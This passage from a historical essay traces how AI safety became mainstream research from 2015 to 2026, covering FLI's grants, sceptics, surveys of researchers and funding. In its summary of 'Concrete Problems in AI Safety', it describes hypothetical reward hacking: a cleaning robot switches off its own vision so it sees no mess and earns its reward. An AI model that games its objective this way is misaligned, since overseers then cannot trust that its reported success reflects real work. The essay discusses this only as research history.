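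It did identify nine projects that looked promising and probably would not have happened without the competition, and another four that seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements, because nobody had studied the projects in depth. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the events of January 2015 led to research that would not otherwise have existed, though it covers at most about a third of the grants.

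The letter also affected government funding. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is a small example, but subjects become ordinary academic work through changes like this, because most American computer scientists depend far more on public money than on private donors.

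### What had changed by December

In its annual report, FLI presented several other events as results of its work. One was AAAI's January workshop on ethics, which FLI placed "in spring of 2015" but which came too soon after Puerto Rico to be a result of it. The workshop's proceedings include a paper by Tegmark. AAAI also already had a committee on the ethics and impact of AI, since Francesca Rossi signed the letter as its co-chair. AAAI was moving in this direction anyway, and FLI's contribution was publicity. At AAAI's January meeting, Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI, and Tegmark presented the new grants.

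Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been in San Juan, gave a different explanation for the new interest that same winter. He thought the conference and letter might mark "a pivotal moment", but he attributed the timing to deep learning. Progress in speech, vision and driverless cars had brought a new urgency to effects on society that once seemed remote. Selman had explained the change of mood in much the same way.

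By December the most prominent sceptics had not changed their minds. At the NIPS symposium, Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. LeCun argued that machines would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and said he could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into them. He had signed the letter to which the research agenda was attached, but his objection does not answer the agenda's argument, which does not depend on anyone building in such an instinct. Legg replied that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized", and that people should prepare before they needed the answers. Conn reported that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start safety research, and hardly at all about whether anyone should do it.

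Other leaders of the field thought the debate had already gone too far. In the collection by Eaton and colleagues, Subbarao Kambhampati, AAAI's president-elect, complained about a "doomsday preoccupation" in the press and wrote that AI researchers were partly to blame. He wanted them to emphasise AI's benefits rather than dwell on safety and security. Rossi, in the same collection, was pleased that AAAI and IJCAI had begun to discuss AI's ethical and social effects "in a very significant way" in 2015. She had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and held one of FLI's grants, so she was not a detached witness. But Kambhampati, who regretted the trend, also assumed that AI's dangers had become a prominent subject.

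The sharpest attack came from outside the field, in a December report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. In it, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, called the new concern about AI "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, attributed three claims to him: that the campaigners opposed AI, that an arms race in autonomous weapons was nothing to worry about, and that research on long-term safety was unnecessary and might cost the field its funding.

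Their best reply was that AI had attracted more investment than ever before during the two years in which the debate had been growing. They also pointed out that safety research was meant to let AI continue, since a serious accident could destroy public confidence in it. They were less convincing when they cited the thousands of researchers who had signed FLI's letters on beneficial AI and autonomous weapons, because someone could sign the first without sharing their long-term concerns. Still, they could not have cited those letters a year earlier. By Tegmark's account, mainstream researchers used to dismiss talk of AI risk as "Luddite". The insult was still in use in December 2015, but its targets now included AAAI's president and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

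OpenAI launched the same month, as a nonprofit. Two of its founders, Musk and Sutskever, had been in Puerto Rico, but a third, Sam Altman, is not on the participant list. Russell and Tegmark described its whole $1 billion as an investment in "beneficial AI research". That description was generous, because OpenAI's main business was to build more capable AI, and Conn wrote only that its researchers would be able to address safety problems "as they come up". The conference may have helped by bringing Musk together with leading researchers. But he had been warning about AI since 2014 and could afford to act on his fears, so he might well have backed such a company without the conference.

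## AI safety in mainstream research from 2016 to 2026

FLI's 2015 grants reached few people in deep learning. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a research agenda aimed at those people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set superintelligence aside and asked how machine-learning systems come to have accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

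- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but people cannot check every decision it makes.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
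- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

For each problem, Amodei and colleagues discussed possible solutions and suggested experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings. But the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers can work on this problem without having any opinion about superintelligence.

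Much of the material in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was already familiar. FLI's research agenda had described a robot vacuum cleaner that games its objective, and machine-learning researchers had studied robustness and safe exploration for years. The paper's main novelty was its argument for working on these problems. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to vague speculation. They cited Davis's critical review of *Superintelligence* in support, and discussed MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute under the heading "Futurist Community".

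FLI nevertheless had some influence on the paper. It cites the 2015 open letter, the research priorities document, and a talk Percy Liang gave at the 2015 NIPS symposium, which FLI staff had helped to organise. One of its authors, Paul Christiano, had support from a 2015 grant. But Amodei and colleagues named earlier informal writing by two of them as an inspiration, so they might well have written something similar without FLI.

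Machine-learning conferences began to cover AI safety in the same year. Deep-learning researchers published mostly at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. ICML hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", whose title did not include the word "safety".

Also in 2016, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which established alignment as a research area in a leading computer science department. His 2015 alignment grant from FLI probably helped, but he had been raising the subject for years.

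### What Krueger saw

David Krueger, who had faced mockery as a master's student in Montreal, was starting his doctorate around this time and remembers 2016 as the beginning of a more respectful period. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They said that was cool and described their own work, on topics such as computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as if he belonged to a cult. Yoshua Bengio soon came to see the concern as valid, but thought a few people studying it were enough for the time being.

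This resembles Tegmark's account of a taboo that disappeared. But Krueger credits *Concrete Problems*, the founding of OpenAI and the first safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference (probably the one at ICML). He doesn't mention the Puerto Rico conference or the 2015 letter among the causes. He may overrate *Concrete Problems*, since he gave detailed feedback on it before publication. Still, he worked in one of the main deep-learning groups and would probably have noticed if the conference had changed many minds there.

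In Krueger's account, most researchers became interested in alignment only when they needed it. Large language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do a great deal, but getting them to do it took skill, so making a model follow its user's wishes became commercially valuable. Students wanted to work on alignment while their professors told them it was a waste of time, but within a few years the field accepted it as a central technical problem. Most of the newcomers did not think it had anything to do with human extinction, and Krueger calls the version of AI safety that became mainstream "sanitized".

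Concern about extinction itself spread later. From 2021, and more so in 2022, Krueger found that established professors were coming to him in alarm to ask what they should do. Even then, researchers often hinted at the subject first to see how a colleague would react. Krueger complained in *Facing AI extinction* (April 2023) that many researchers still downplayed the danger.

In 2026 Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He was urging the committee to support an international slowdown or pause in AI development, and a story of suppressed warnings helped his case, but the testimony fits his longer account. He entered the field around 2012, so the taboo would have lasted until at least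 2019. If he is right, the conference did not end the taboo on extinction risk, although it may have helped make other safety research respectable.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra of Harvard recalls that academics viewed alignment with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

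### What surveys and counts show

AI Impacts, which received one of the smaller 2015 grants, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare the answers:

| Survey | Who received invitations | Response rate | Answers to this question | Wanted more safety research |
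|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Somewhat above 15% | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | Authors from six venues | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |

The surveys had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, but AI Impacts put many questions to only a random share of them. The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be explained by who happened to receive the question. Almost all of it came from people who answered "much more". According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), their share rose from 14% to 33%, while the share who answered "more" stayed at 35%.

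Neither ChatGPT nor the public warnings of 2023 can have caused the increase, because the 2022 survey closed in August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A year later, the share had barely changed. Puerto Rico could have contributed, but about half of researchers did not yet want more safety research in 2016, more than a year after the conference. The share in 2014 is unknown. The closest earlier survey is reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when human-level AI might arrive and what risks it might bring, so their results do not provide the missing figure.

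Researchers can want more safety research without fearing extinction. The survey's examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how the public could benefit from AI, as well as long-term existential risk. In all three surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", at 5%. The average was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. These figures do not support Krueger's impression of a sea change in 2022, though the professors who approached him may have been unusually worried or unusually willing to say so.

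The answers about alignment are mixed too. Most researchers accept that it matters, but many do not think it urgent. AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But in 2022 only 27% thought working on it was more valuable at present than working on other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also found that 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

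With response rates this low, worried researchers might have been overrepresented, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that this does not explain the results. The invitation did not mention risk, only about a tenth of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disaster, 5%. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and describes its results as "coming soon".

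Other surveys used different questions and samples. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Ignorance could explain their lack of concern, but unconcerned people also have less reason to read about safety.

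Opinion may have shifted again since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

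The number of people doing the work is harder to measure. MIRI counted fewer than five full-time alignment researchers in mid-2014. In 2026 Krueger told the parliamentary committee that a decade of "thousands of research papers" had failed to explain how existing AI systems work. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. These figures suggest enormous growth, but they measure different things, and many people were moving into every kind of AI work in these years. Counts of safety papers also depend heavily on how safety is defined. *Concrete Problems* cites many papers on robustness and safe exploration from before 2015, and if these were counted, the field would already have been substantial before Puerto Rico.

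### Other explanations for the change

Histories that do not centre on FLI credit a wider range of events. Timelines Wiki dates the "mainstreaming of AI safety" to 2013 through 2022 and lists the Puerto Rico conference as one of several events in 2015. Four other causes could explain much of the change: research agendas written for machine learning researchers, money from effective altruists, progress in language models, and the public warnings of 2023.

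*Concrete Problems* is the clearest example of such an agenda, and FLI played a small part in it. The paper was more useful to deep-learning researchers than FLI's own agenda because it presented safety as a set of experiments they could run on their own systems.

Money from effective altruists soon far exceeded the 2015 grants. Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, more than four times the total of FLI's first round. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this funding network more credible.

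Critics argue that the money built a separate field. According to Transformer, companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, and often share funders, offices and friends. In the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues similarly described AI safety as a close community sustained by web forums, career advice and prize competitions. If these critics are right, some of the field's growth happened outside mainstream research, so not all of it is evidence that ordinary academics changed their minds.

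Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 grants, so the Puerto Rico conference may have brought its money into the field sooner. But GiveWell, which co-founded Open Philanthropy, was already investigating AI risk independently, so the money would probably have come anyway.

The progress of language models is a stronger rival explanation, because it would have made alignment useful even if FLI had never existed. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to do what customers ask, whatever its engineers think about extinction. This commercial need also explains why the field accepted alignment without accepting Krueger's reasons for working on it. Earlier safety research may have affected which methods were ready to meet that need. Many companies relied on reward modelling, in which a second model learns from people's judgements what makes a good answer. Reward modelling is one response to the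 problem of scalable oversight, which Christiano had helped to define while he had FLI's support.

The public warnings of 2023 came after most of the measured change in researchers' opinions, but they made extinction much easier to discuss. In March FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. FLI had also published an open letter in 2015, but this one asked for far more. In May the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that Krueger had initiated. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind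 and Anthropic.

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction, and in 2023 they signed a statement specifically about the risk of extinction. Krueger had been worried since before FLI existed, and ChatGPT probably made so many people ready to listen. That November the British government held an international AI safety summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration. The effect on governments was thus much clearer than the effect on researchers, whose answers to AI Impacts' survey that autumn had hardly changed.

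Leading researchers now give such warnings in much stronger terms. In September 2026 Christiano, by then at Anthropic, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that some of the field's best-known figures backed him. Ten years earlier, Christiano and his co-authors had left such scenarios out of *Concrete Problems* because they thought machine-learning researchers could discuss safety more productively without them.
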